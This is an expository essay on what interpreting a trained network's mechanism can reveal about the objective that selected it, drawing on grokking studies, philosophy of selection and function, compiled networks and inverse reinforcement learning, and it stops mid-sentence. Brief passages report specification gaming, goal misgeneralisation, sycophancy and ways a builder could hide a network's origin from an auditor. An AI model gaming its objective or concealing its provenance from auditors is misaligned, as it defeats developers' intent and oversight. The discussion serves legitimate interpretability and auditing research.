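# What reading a neural network's mechanism can and cannot reveal about the objective that selected it

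## Background: how a network is selected and how its workings are read

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. Developers choose a measure of performance, a body of data and a procedure that alters the weights step by step, then decide which of the resulting networks to keep. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers only need to design this training process, and that they almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation a trained network carries out by studying its weights and internal activity. An auditor might hope to learn something about the network's past from the same analysis, especially which objective was used to select it.

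### Training, on the example of one small network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network small enough to analyze completely. The network does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. It receives two numbers *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 112, and returns a probability for each of the 113 possible answers. It is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the design used in modern language models. Its four attention heads move information between positions in the input and feed 512 simple units called neurons. The reported dimensions imply roughly 226,000 weights.

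The weights start out as random numbers. The *random seed*, an integer that starts the computer's random number generator, determines which ones. At this point the network can only guess, and the *loss* measures how bad the guesses are. The usual loss for a task like this is cross-entropy:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p_θ(c | a, b)

Here θ stands for all the weights, N for the number of training examples, and p_θ(c | a, b) for the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer *c*. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers has a loss of log 113, about 4.73.

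*Gradient descent* brings the loss down. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The optimizer, the program that updates the weights, moves each one a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient and repeats. The simplest rule is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η sets the step size. Nanda and colleagues used a refinement called AdamW, with *weight decay*, which also shrinks every weight towards zero at each step, by 0.1 per cent at their settings. They trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes, over 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

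A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights from some point during training. Measuring the network at checkpoints was useful in this experiment because training had three phases. In the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs but still failed on the test pairs. From then until about epoch 9,400, a general method of adding formed in the weights, while the test loss hardly changed. Then weight decay removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*. It did not occur without weight decay or a similar pressure. Memorising had already brought the training loss close to zero, so that loss alone does not explain why the optimizer produced a network that can add.

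Larger models are trained in several stages. In *pretraining*, developers train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In *fine-tuning*, they continue training from those weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. For the small network, this would be like training the finished adder further on subtraction. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from such "post-training".

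*Reinforcement learning* is a common method at this later stage. It doesn't need a list of right answers, only a score, called the *reward*, for whatever the model produces. The optimizer raises the probability of outputs that received a high reward. People can supply the scores. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from hundreds of human judgements about which of two videos looked more like a backflip. The adder could learn this way too. It would draw an answer at random from its own probabilities and receive 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Its average reward would then be the probability of the correct answer, whereas cross-entropy uses the logarithm of that probability. The two objectives are different, but a network that gives every correct answer a probability of 1 is the best possible under both.

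### Reading the finished network

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that "We specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Interpretability researchers want to recover a network's *mechanism*, which is the computation it carries out, described by its parts and how they cause its outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) connect this aim to a long-standing idea in the philosophy of science. A mechanistic explanation, in biology as much as in computing, shows how a phenomenon arises from the organised causal interactions of parts, so it also indicates where one could intervene to change the phenomenon. Recovering a mechanism requires *white-box access*, which includes the network's weights and internal activity, whereas *black-box access* is limited to inputs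 and outputs.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into decomposing the network, describing what each component does, and checking the description. Single neurons are hard to use as components because many of them respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have moved to *features*. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure in the space of the network's internal activity, often a direction, whose activation both predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects how the network handles it. A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a particular behaviour.

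Nanda and colleagues found both in the adder, and the method they uncovered is not one that a person would be likely to use:

1. The first weights turn *a* and *b* into positions on circles. For a handful of frequencies *k*, the network computes the sine and cosine of w_k·a and w_k·b, where w_k = 2πk/113.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values by a school identity, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, and its counterpart for the sine. Here x is the angle w_k·a and y is the angle w_k·b, so the result is the cosine and sine of w_k(a+b). Adding two numbers has become adding two rotations.
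3. For every candidate answer *c*, the last weights compute cos(w_k(a+b−c)) and sum the results over the frequencies. The sum is largest when *c* is the correct answer.

The network needs several frequencies because a single wave scores some wrong answers almost as high as the correct one. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so it falls far below the correct answer when the two waves are added. The main network in the study relied on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sines and cosines at these frequencies are its features, and the chain from the first weights to the last is its circuit.

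A description like this could still reflect a pattern that the researcher sees but the network doesn't use, so it needs causal tests. The most common is *ablation*, which means removing a part and seeing what changes. Barez and colleagues call a circuit necessary for a behaviour if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own. The adder does well on both tests. When Nanda and colleagues deleted any one of the five frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. When they deleted everything except those five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been slight noise. A good ablation also needs a control, since removing almost anything from a network may do some harm. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), a study of addition modulo 31, compared removing the strongest frequencies with removing the same number at random, over 20 random draws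 per network. A related test, *patching*, replaces one part's activity with the same part's activity on a different input.

Researchers also use probes and sparse autoencoders to study large models. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activity at one location by combining a few directions at a time from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept. None of these tools yet comes close to a full account of a large model. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour it is supposed to account for.

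There may also be more than one good account of the same network. Williams and colleagues argue against searching for a single true decomposition because different levels of description serve different purposes. One can describe even the adder by its five frequencies or by its individual neurons, 433 of which closely follow a single frequency.

Nanda and colleagues trained the adder again with four other random seeds and the same setup. All of these networks used the same method and reached test losses close to the main network's (between 2.05 and 2.33 × 10⁻⁷, against 2.4 × 10⁻⁷), but their frequencies differed. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used only 40, 44 and 53. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later explained where such differences come from. It proves that, in a two-layer network, frequencies compete within each neuron during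 training, and the one with the largest starting magnitude and the best starting alignment between the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights wins. A researcher who finds frequency 14 in the finished adder has thus learned something about its random starting weights, since 9 would have served the task just as well.

### Five things that go by the name "objective"

People who ask what a model's objective is may mean any of five things, which can all differ for a single model. Suppose a firm wants its video recommendation model to leave users satisfied. Satisfaction is hard to measure, so the engineers use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for every click. They train six candidates with different seeds and settings, test each on a sample of users for a month, and release the one with the fewest cancelled subscriptions. The released model internally estimates how long a user will stay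 and picks videos that raise this estimate, because long sessions brought more clicks during training. An outside researcher who has only the logs looks for a scoring rule that accounts for the recommendations, and finds that a preference for short clips with alarming titles fits best.

| Term | Meaning | In the video service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer intent | What the people who trained the model wanted it to do | Satisfy users |
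| Training objective | The loss or reward that the developers gave the optimizer | Clicks |
| Selection criterion | Whatever actually decided which weights survived, including any later choice among models | Clicks within each training run, then cancellations across the six candidates |
| Pursued goal | An outcome that the finished model represents and chooses actions to bring about, if it has one | Long sessions |
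| Revealed objective | A reward function that an observer fits to the model's behaviour | Short clips with alarming titles |

The example is invented, but several of the gaps in it are well documented. Rudner and Toner describe a tool that Amazon built to rate job applicants and trained on the résumés of people it had previously hired. Amazon wanted to find strong candidates, but the training objective rewarded resemblance to past hires, and the tool learned to mark down résumés that contained phrases such as "women's chess club captain". In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designers intended.

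Recommendation services face this gap when a recommender steers people towards options that engage them but leave them dissatisfied. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) traces this problem to the difference between what tempts users and what serves their long-term interests. Engineers have tried many stand-ins for satisfaction, and the literature review in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) covers clicks, likes and time spent on a video. It also cites evidence that questionnaire answers track users' true preferences better than behaviour does. Each stand-in is a different training objective, though the intent behind all of them may be the same.

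The pursued goal can also differ from the training objective even when the developers specified the reward correctly. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) calls it *goal misgeneralisation* when a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its developers did not want. Many networks have no pursued goal at all. The adder computes sums, and nothing in its mechanism represents an outcome that it selects answers to bring about. A simpler recommender that estimated the chance of a click for each video and sorted the list by those estimates would at most be a borderline case of having a pursued goal.

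Rudner and Toner use a three-level scheme that only partly overlaps with the table. Their "ideal specification" is the developer intent, their "design specification" is the training objective, and their "revealed specification" is what the system actually does in use. The table's revealed objective is a reward function inferred from that behaviour, usually by *inverse reinforcement learning*, which assumes that the behaviour serves some reward and tries to identify that reward. The three-level scheme has no separate place for the pursued goal or the selection criterion. That is reasonable in a brief about how to write good objectives, where the developers already know how they chose their model. An auditor who has only the finished weights does not know this and has to keep all five apart.

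### What evidence can and cannot fix

Suppose we know only that two numbers add up to 10. They could be 3 and 7, or 4 and 6, or −90 and 100, and hearing the sum again would not narrow the options. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of the available kind would determine it uniquely. The two numbers are not identifiable from their sum, because different pairs produce the same sum.

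Two refinements of the example also apply to harder cases. If both numbers are whole and neither is negative, only eleven ordered pairs add up to 10. The numbers are then *partially identifiable*: the evidence narrows them down to a known set of alternatives. If the person also reports that the first number exceeds the second by 4, the answer is 7 and 3. This report settles the question because it is a different kind of evidence, and more reports of the sum would not have helped. Some facts were known even before the pair was identified, since the sum alone showed that the average was 5.

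Swapping two of the adder's 512 neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output unchanged. Someone with black-box access could therefore test all 12,769 inputs without learning the order of the neurons, while someone with white-box access can see it directly. Whether a question can be answered depends on the access one has and the assumptions one is willing to make. Interpretability researchers often leave those assumptions unstated. *Position* (2026) criticizes this practice, audits ten studies in the field, and demands that researchers disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims.

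Someone with white-box access to a network can read every weight, but the selection criterion is part of how those weights were produced, and two different criteria might have produced the same weights. If that person also understood every computation in the finished network, how much could they infer about what selected it, and about what it now pursues, if it pursues anything?

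## The argument, and the difference between being selected and being selected for

An auditor who understood every computation in a network would still face a short argument that this knowledge does not reveal what selected it:

1. A complete mechanism fixes what the network does on every input.
2. The selection criterion is a causal fact about the past.
3. Different criteria can yield the same mechanism.
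4. So the mechanism alone does not fix the criterion.

Premise 1 assumes that the auditor has the model's complete mechanism, which is more than anyone has for a large model. From it, the auditor can work out the model's response to every input, including inputs that never came up in training. (If the model draws its outputs at random, the mechanism fixes their probabilities.) For the small adder, these responses would fill a table with 12,769 rows.

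Premise 2 explains why the criterion is missing from such a table. The events that led the optimizer and the developers to keep these weights were over before the auditor arrived. They may have left traces, but the auditor has to infer the events from those traces.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3, and a simple case shows that the premise can be true. Under plain gradient descent, an engineer who doubles the loss and halves the step size makes exactly the same updates, because θ − (η/2)∇(2L) = θ − η∇L. Two runs from the same seed would therefore end with identical weights, although they had different training objectives. This example is trivial, since L and 2L rank every network in the same order. It is harder to find an example in which the objectives differ in substance. The best possible adder is the same under cross-entropy and average reward, but gradient descent would take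 a different path under each and stop slightly short of perfection, so the finished weights would probably differ. Proofs that many rewards fit a single policy, or rule for choosing actions, give premise 3 broader support. The main objection is that training often leaves traces in the weights.

### Entailment and evidence

The claim that the mechanism does not fix the criterion can mean three things. The first is that the mechanism does not logically entail the criterion, because the full mechanism is consistent with more than one. The second is that the mechanism is weak evidence, so learning it should barely change anyone's estimate of what the criterion was. The third is that nobody can in practice extract whatever evidence the mechanism holds. The argument establishes only the first.

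Bayes' rule makes the gap visible. For two candidate criteria A and B and a mechanism M,

P(A | M) / P(B | M) = [P(M | A) / P(M | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The last factor is the odds before anyone reads the network, and the left-hand side is the odds afterwards. Premise 3 requires only that P(M | A) and P(M | B) are both above zero. Suppose that half of all training runs under A produce M, and one in a million under B does. M then entails neither criterion, but it multiplies the odds on A by 500,000. The evidence would be weak only if the two probabilities were close together, and the argument gives no reason to think they usually are. Palaeontologists likewise learn a great deal from fossils, even though a fossil doesn't logically entail that an animal once lived.

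Some experiments suggest that a network's weights contain information about its training. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) summarises work by Takehi and colleagues, who gave a language model the raw weights of small networks. The model could name the game that a network had learned to play and the language of the text that a tiny transformer had learned from. It could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (prone to flatter its users), but it succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns. Based on its own tests, the 2026 paper describes such reading more cautiously, as "local arithmetic plus priors" rather than a tracing of the computation. Some of the model's success may have come from the last factor in the formula, its knowledge of what people usually train networks to do. Naming a game is also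 easier than naming the reward used to teach it.

Whether evidence is usable depends on the reader. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes programs that construct networks without any training. One builds a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, with several counters and a small state machine, then shuffles and rescales the units to keep anyone from reading the design off the weights. The language model Astra nevertheless passed all 478 problems with constructed weights. It did worse on problems whose answers depended on data it had not seen, where its pass rate fell from 78 per cent at the easiest level to 55 per cent at the hardest. A selection criterion is more like the unseen data than the scrambled counters, because it was never part of the network.

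### The sorting toy and the heart

Evolutionary biologists can also examine an organism in detail and still have to work out why its ancestors survived. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober offers a useful distinction for this and explains it with a toy. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) describes the toy as containing balls of three sizes and a stack of disks, with large holes in the top disk and smaller ones further down. All the large balls are red, all the medium ones are yellow and all the small ones are green. When someone shakes the toy, the red balls stay at the top and the green balls fall to the bottom.

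Sober's toy selects the small balls, because only they fit through the holes and reach the bottom. These balls are also the green ones, so the toy selects the green balls too. But they get through because of their size, and a small red ball would have fallen just as far. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small size.

The heart is the biological counterpart. Suppose only some animals in a population have hearts, and every heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Some generations later, all the animals have hearts, so pumping and thumping are both universal. The animals that thumped had more offspring on average than those that didn't, but presumably only the pumping helped them survive.

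Sober defines selection for a trait causally. There is selection for T in a population if and only if having T causes organisms to reproduce more successfully in that population. Selection of T is statistical and requires only that individuals with T are fitter on average than those without it, for whatever reason, as Sober explains in an earlier paper, *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008).

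The same definition works for networks if "kept" replaces "reproduced". There was selection for a property if having that property caused the optimizer or the developers to keep the network. In the invented video service, long sessions brought more clicks, so there was selection for lengthening sessions even though the reward counted only clicks. Suppose the videos that kept people watching also tended to have loud music, and the music made no difference to clicks. The finished model might favour loud music too, even though there was no selection for that preference. An auditor who read the mechanism would find a part that estimates session length and a bias towards loud videos, but could not tell from them which one had brought the clicks. Neither is the criterion the reward used, which was clicks.

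### Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this distinction in their 2010 book *What Darwin Got Wrong*. They were concerned with coextensive traits, which are traits that exactly the same organisms have, such as pumping and thumping. Sober reconstructs their argument about two such traits, T and T*, as follows:

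1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, then certain counterfactuals must be true. For example, if the two traits came apart, T would spread and T* would not.
2. These counterfactuals can be true only if natural selection is an agent with intentions, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on its context.
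5. So there is never selection for T without selection for T*.

Sober accepts steps 1 and 3 but disputes steps 2 and 4. Against step 4, he points out that there are laws of gravity even though the gravitational force on the Earth also depends on a great many things. Biology also has general models that support counterfactuals. For example, Ronald Fisher's model of the sex ratio implies that when there is a surplus of males, there will be selection for producing daughters, provided that mating is random and that sons and daughters take the same resources to rear. Against step 2, Sober asks why a causal claim about selection needs a law, since Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that mud can have caused Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo without any laws about mud.

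Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini (2011) narrowed the dispute in a reply to their critics, *What Darwin Got Wrong: Update for the paperback edition*. They agree that there is a fact about which of two coextensive traits causes fitness, and that scientists can discover it by experiment. They deny only that the theory of natural selection can account for the difference, arguing that natural selection can respond only to the correlation between a trait and fitness, which is the same for both traits. They also reject Sober's definition of "there was selection for T" as "T caused reproductive success". If the two mean the same thing, they argue, selection for T cannot explain why T caused reproductive success, just as John's being a bachelor doesn't explain his being an unmarried man. Sober answers that the theory needs no further step between a trait's causing success and there being selection for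 it, because these are the same thing.

The distinction can be used for networks whichever side is right. Both sides accept that causes differ from mere correlates. Step 2 also requires either an agent with intentions or a set of laws, and machine learning has something close to each, since developers have intentions and the optimizer follows an explicit rule. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini make a similar concession about farm animals. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk also got floppy ears and curly tails, but we can ask the breeders which traits they were breeding for.

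Their exchange about the toy is more instructive for an auditor. Fodor had retold it with round and square marbles and a filter with round holes. In the passage Sober quotes, Fodor grants that the filter sorts for shape and says that the filter's structure makes this true. Someone who looked only at the marbles that got through would find that they were round and red, but would have to look at the holes to learn which property mattered. A finished network corresponds to one of the marbles, and the training setup corresponds to the filter.

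Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected that what a sieve sorts for depends on its user. A cook sifting flour wants the smallest particles, while a prospector panning for gold wants the largest. Sober replies that one can stipulate either aim for the toy, and that in both cases there is selection for size rather than colour. He adds that in nature the criterion of success is unambiguous, because selection favours whatever enhances survival and reproduction. This part of the reply does not carry over to networks, because an auditor must infer what counted as success from the network's traits, whereas biologists already know what counts as success and want to know which traits brought it about.

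### What experiments on the present can show

Sober's main reply is that biologists use experiments to separate the effects of traits that occur together. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that someone who gets tipsy on whisky with ice can find the cause this way, by drinking whisky without ice and then iced water without whisky. Biologists could likewise stop hearts from pumping while letting them thump, or muffle the thumps while the pumping continued, and compare how well the animals did. If two genes always occur together in the wild, geneticists can knock out either one in the laboratory, or both.

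Sober notes in passing that questions about selection in past populations are questions about the past. This doesn't affect his dispute with Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, but it matters a good deal here. An experiment on living animals shows which traits help them now. A biologist needs further evidence, for instance about ancestral environments or related species, to conclude that the same traits spread for the same reason long ago. The reason may have changed, because a trait can begin to spread under one kind of selection and continue under another. Accordingly, Sober counts a trait as an adaptation for doing X only if it evolved because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it caused X.

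Ablation is the equivalent experiment on a network. It showed that the trained adder needs each of its five frequencies, but a study of the training process was needed to explain why it uses frequency 14 rather than frequency 9.

Ablation also requires the researcher to choose a measure of damage. Nanda and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which they knew was the training objective. Someone who knew nothing about the training could delete the same frequencies and measure the share of correct answers or the average size of the errors. A part essential to addition would probably look essential on all three measures, so the researcher could not tell from the experiment which one the optimizer had used. Geneticists who knock out a gene don't have this problem, because they already know to count offspring.

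### Two accounts of function

Philosophers disagree about why the heart's function is to pump blood and not to thump. On the *selected-effects* account, a trait's function is whatever it was selected for doing. Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, gives three reasons for this view. First, it distinguishes functions from lucky accidents. A nose helps its owner breathe and also holds up glasses, but only helping with breathing is its function. Second, it lets a statement of function explain why a trait exists, as when biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes deter biting flies. Third, it explains how a trait can malfunction. A broken arm still has its function, even though it can't perform it, because its history of selection hasn't changed.

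On a *causal-role* account, a part's function is what it contributes to some present capacity of the system that contains it, regardless of the part's history. On some versions, the investigator chooses the capacity. Elber-Dorozko, in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, mentions that someone who builds stethoscopes might reasonably treat thumping as the heart's function. Garson accepts that biologists use "function" in both senses.

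Interpretability yields causal-role functions. When researchers report that the adder's attention heads and neurons combine sines and cosines, they are describing a contribution to the present output, which ablation can confirm. A claim that training produced those neurons *in order to* combine sines and cosines would be a selected-effects claim, which would need evidence about training. The two are easy to confuse because "the function of" can refer to either. Elber-Dorozko recounts a well-known warning from Jonas and Kording, who applied standard neuroscientific methods to a microprocessor as it started up one of three video games. The methods picked out what looked like "Donkey Kong" transistors and "Space Invaders" transistors, although no engineer had designed a transistor for either game.

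The selected-effects account began with traits that organisms pass on to their offspring. A network has no offspring, and gradient descent repeatedly changes a single network. Garson's extension of the account helps here because it does not require reproduction. He defines a trait's function as the activity that caused it to reproduce *or persist* better than its alternatives within a population. This covers trial-and-error learning, in which an animal tries several behaviours and the one that brings food persists.

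It also covers competition between synapses, the connections between neurons. In experiments from the 1960s, researchers covered one eye of newborn kittens. Over the next few months, most neurons in the kittens' visual cortex came to respond only to the open eye. Disuse alone could not explain this, because kittens with both eyes covered kept a normal share of neurons that responded to both eyes. The synapses serving the open eye had displaced those serving the covered eye. Garson concludes that the surviving synapses acquired a new function, which is to do what caused them to survive.

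This broader account needs a limit to exclude cases like rocks on a beach. Hard rocks outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks the function of a rock's hardness is to withstand the waves. Garson first answered that rocks do not form a population, since one rock's survival does not affect another's. Critics replied that rocks can grind each other down. Garson then required, in *Functions and Populations* (2024), that members of a population affect each other's prospects through their use of common resources.

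Garson's examples are biological, so applying them to training takes some interpretation. A choice among six finished candidates for one release fits quite well, as does the competition between frequencies in the adder. An update that strengthens a useful weight without anything else losing out is more doubtful. It resembles Hebb's rule, by which neurons that are often active together become more strongly connected, and Garson holds that this rule alone creates no new functions because it involves no selection. The argument about criteria is unaffected either way, since premise 2 requires only that something caused these weights to be the ones that remained.

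### The light bulb and Swampman

Elber-Dorozko imagines a scientist who comes across a light bulb for the first time. She notices that it gives off heat and tries to explain how by building a model that is good at giving off heat, a radiator. Her model has some success, since both objects warm up when connected to electricity. But she has missed how the bulb produces its heat, which is through a mechanism designed to produce light.

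This example supports the argument less than it seems to, because the scientist doesn't have the mechanism. She has only one of the bulb's effects and a model that reproduces it. If she took the bulb apart, she would find a thin filament inside a transparent glass shell, which is a strange way to build a heater. The full mechanism would therefore be good evidence that the bulb was made for light, but not proof. A farmer might buy such bulbs to keep chicks warm and throw out the ones that ran too cool. The farmer would then be selecting for heat among bulbs designed for light, and taking apart a surviving bulb would not reveal that selection.

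Elber-Dorozko argues from history to mechanism. Neuroscientists often train a network on a task and then treat it as a model of the brain, because they think evolution or learning optimised the brain for something similar. She objects that the brain may perform the task only as a side effect. A network trained to distinguish zebras from tigers might simply check for black and white, while people, who also have to tell zebras from cats and zebra crossings, are unlikely to do it that way. If training on a narrow task tends to produce a narrow mechanism, then a narrow mechanism is some evidence of narrow training. Elber-Dorozko accepts that history and mechanism are each evidence about the other. She also says that two systems can perform a task in the same way despite very different histories, so she would agree that a mechanism does not entail a particular history.

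Swampman is the extreme case of a mechanism without the usual history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) retells Donald Davidson's thought experiment, in which a bolt of lightning hits a swamp and, by pure chance, creates an exact physical copy of a person. Swampman's heart pumps and thumps like any other. Pumping is its function on a causal-role account, but on the selected-effects account the heart has no function because it doesn't descend from earlier hearts.

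A program that wrote random bits might happen to write the exact weights of the adder. Every test an auditor could run on the weights of this "swamp network" would give the same result as before, though no loss had played any part in producing them. A mechanism therefore does not entail a training objective, or any selection at all. This possibility does not affect the strength of the evidence, because such an accident is so unlikely. If the adder's roughly 226,000 weights take up 32 bits each, the chance of this happening is about 1 in 2 to the power of 7.2 million. Elber-Dorozko argues similarly that because "swamp-people never happen", Swampman is no reason to ignore history.

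Swampman causes more trouble for the question of what a model now pursues. If the lightning duplicated a hungry person, Swampman would go looking for food, and it seems natural to say that he wants to eat. The definition of a pursued goal doesn't mention selection, but it does require that the system represent an outcome, and some philosophers hold that representation depends on history. On their view, an internal state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and past selection gave it that function. Swampman would at first represent nothing, and so would have no goals. Landau and Keren describe Nicholas Shea's softer position, that Swampman's states would acquire content once he began to interact with the world and learn from feedback.

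If a view of this kind is right, an auditor needs to know some history even to establish what a model pursues today. Trained models do have such a history. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that certain language models, especially those fine-tuned on human feedback, have the causal and historical relations to the world that meaning requires. But someone who has only the weights must infer those relations. Interpretability researchers mostly avoid the issue by using a less demanding notion. Features, as Barez and colleagues define them, need no history, so Swampman's brain would contain them from the first moment.

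### Networks that nobody trained

Like lightning, a compiler can produce a network without training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short, readable programs into the weights of a transformer. One of these programs reads a string of letters and computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the string x, a, c, x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

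Tracr first lays out the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each operation can take. It then translates the operations one at a time. An operation on a single letter, such as checking whether it is an x, becomes a layer of neurons, and an operation that gathers information from other positions becomes an attention head. Tracr assigns these components to layers, gives each variable its own directions in the network's internal activity, and writes out the weight matrices. The network for counting x's has 14 internal dimensions. Twelve encode the input, one records whether the current letter is an x, and one holds the running fraction.

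An auditor who read this network perfectly would find a method for computing a fraction. The network was made without a loss, a reward or data, but the auditor could reasonably guess that someone had trained it on strings of letters, perhaps to minimise squared error. The auditor would still be right to think that somebody wanted to count x's. The mechanism is therefore fairly strong evidence of the developer's intent, even though there was no training objective to infer.

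Lindner and colleagues write that weights like these "could, in principle, be learned". If so, a compiler and an optimizer could produce the same mechanism, as premise 3 requires, but this doesn't show that an optimizer would. In an experiment reported in *Tracr*, the researchers used gradient descent to compress compiled networks into fewer internal dimensions, training only one new matrix to reproduce the output of every original layer. The counting network went from 14 dimensions to 6 without getting worse. A network for sorting numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but even this limited training changed its mechanism. The outputs of its layers no longer matched the originals (their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match), and it used one dimension and a numerical scale where the compiled version had used a separate dimension for each position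 to which a number could move.

Since 2026, language models have been able to write a neural network's weights directly. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming for Prediction and Classification of Target Variables* (2026), a model sees a whole dataset and writes out every weight as a number, with no optimizer and no chance to test the result. The values of the weights often show where they came from, even though the network's format is, in the paper's words, "indifferent to their provenance". For example, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a network that a language model wrote to play the video game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer.

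Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. Language models were asked to write networks that play 20 families of unpublished games. When they could also design the architecture, the four strongest models wrote networks that solved 68 to 90 per cent of episodes on new levels. In these networks, 93 per cent of the parameters were exactly zero, and 90 per cent of the rest were small integers or powers of two. When Lehmann trained the best language model's architectures from ordinary starting weights, they solved 1 per cent of episodes. *Spec2Weights* (2026) cites earlier work on the ALTA compiler that also found solutions a network can express but training does not reach.

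Some mechanisms could in principle come from an optimizer but seldom do, so finding one in a network is strong evidence that the network was written rather than trained. This evidence doesn't help an auditor with the harder problem of deciding between two training objectives for a network that was trained.

A builder who wanted to hide a network's origin could remove some of the marks. Many networks use neurons that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying such a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 3 and dividing its outgoing weights by 3 doesn't change the network's outputs, but it breaks a pattern of powers of two. Weights of zero would stay zero. Adding a little random noise to every weight would hide the zeros, but it might also make the network perform much worse. When Lehmann tried this on written networks with a fixed architecture, noise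 no larger than the first update of a standard reinforcement learning method removed most of their success.

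## What behaviour reveals about reward: the results of inverse reinforcement learning

The losses L and 2L can produce the same network, but they differ only trivially as objectives. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) have found much less trivial cases and worked out which rewards an observer could tell apart with unlimited data. Their results concern behaviour, so they apply most directly to an auditor with black-box access. They also indicate what an auditor with white-box access would need to find inside the network to do better.

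### States, actions and rewards

IRL researchers usually describe an agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities τ of moving from one state to another under each action, the probabilities of starting in each state, a reward function R and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. The reward R(s, a, s′) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A language model's situation fits this description if the state is the text so far and each action adds a word.

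A *policy* π gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's *return* is its total reward, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the usual problem of finding a good policy for a given reward, and infers the reward from a policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introduction to the subject, explains the appeal with the example of driving. Writing a reward for good driving by hand would mean listing everything that matters, from red lights to pedestrians, and giving each item a weight. It may be easier to infer the reward from a good driver's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000),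 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, also wanted to use IRL scientifically, to find out what reward a natural system is optimising.

If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy has a return of zero and is therefore optimal, so a zero reward fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell call the general problem *degeneracy*, meaning that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. They suggest choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This excludes the zero reward, but nothing in the behaviour shows that the agent's real reward has a wide margin.

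### Potential shaping

Few developers would train a model with a reward of zero, so an auditor could reasonably ignore that possibility. Potential shaping produces alternatives that are harder to ignore. Engineers often add extra rewards for making progress, because a learner that receives a reward only at the very end may take a long time to find it. Careless additions can distract the learner from the original task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a kind of addition that never does. One gives every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, with Φ = 0 for states where the task ends, and then changes the reward to

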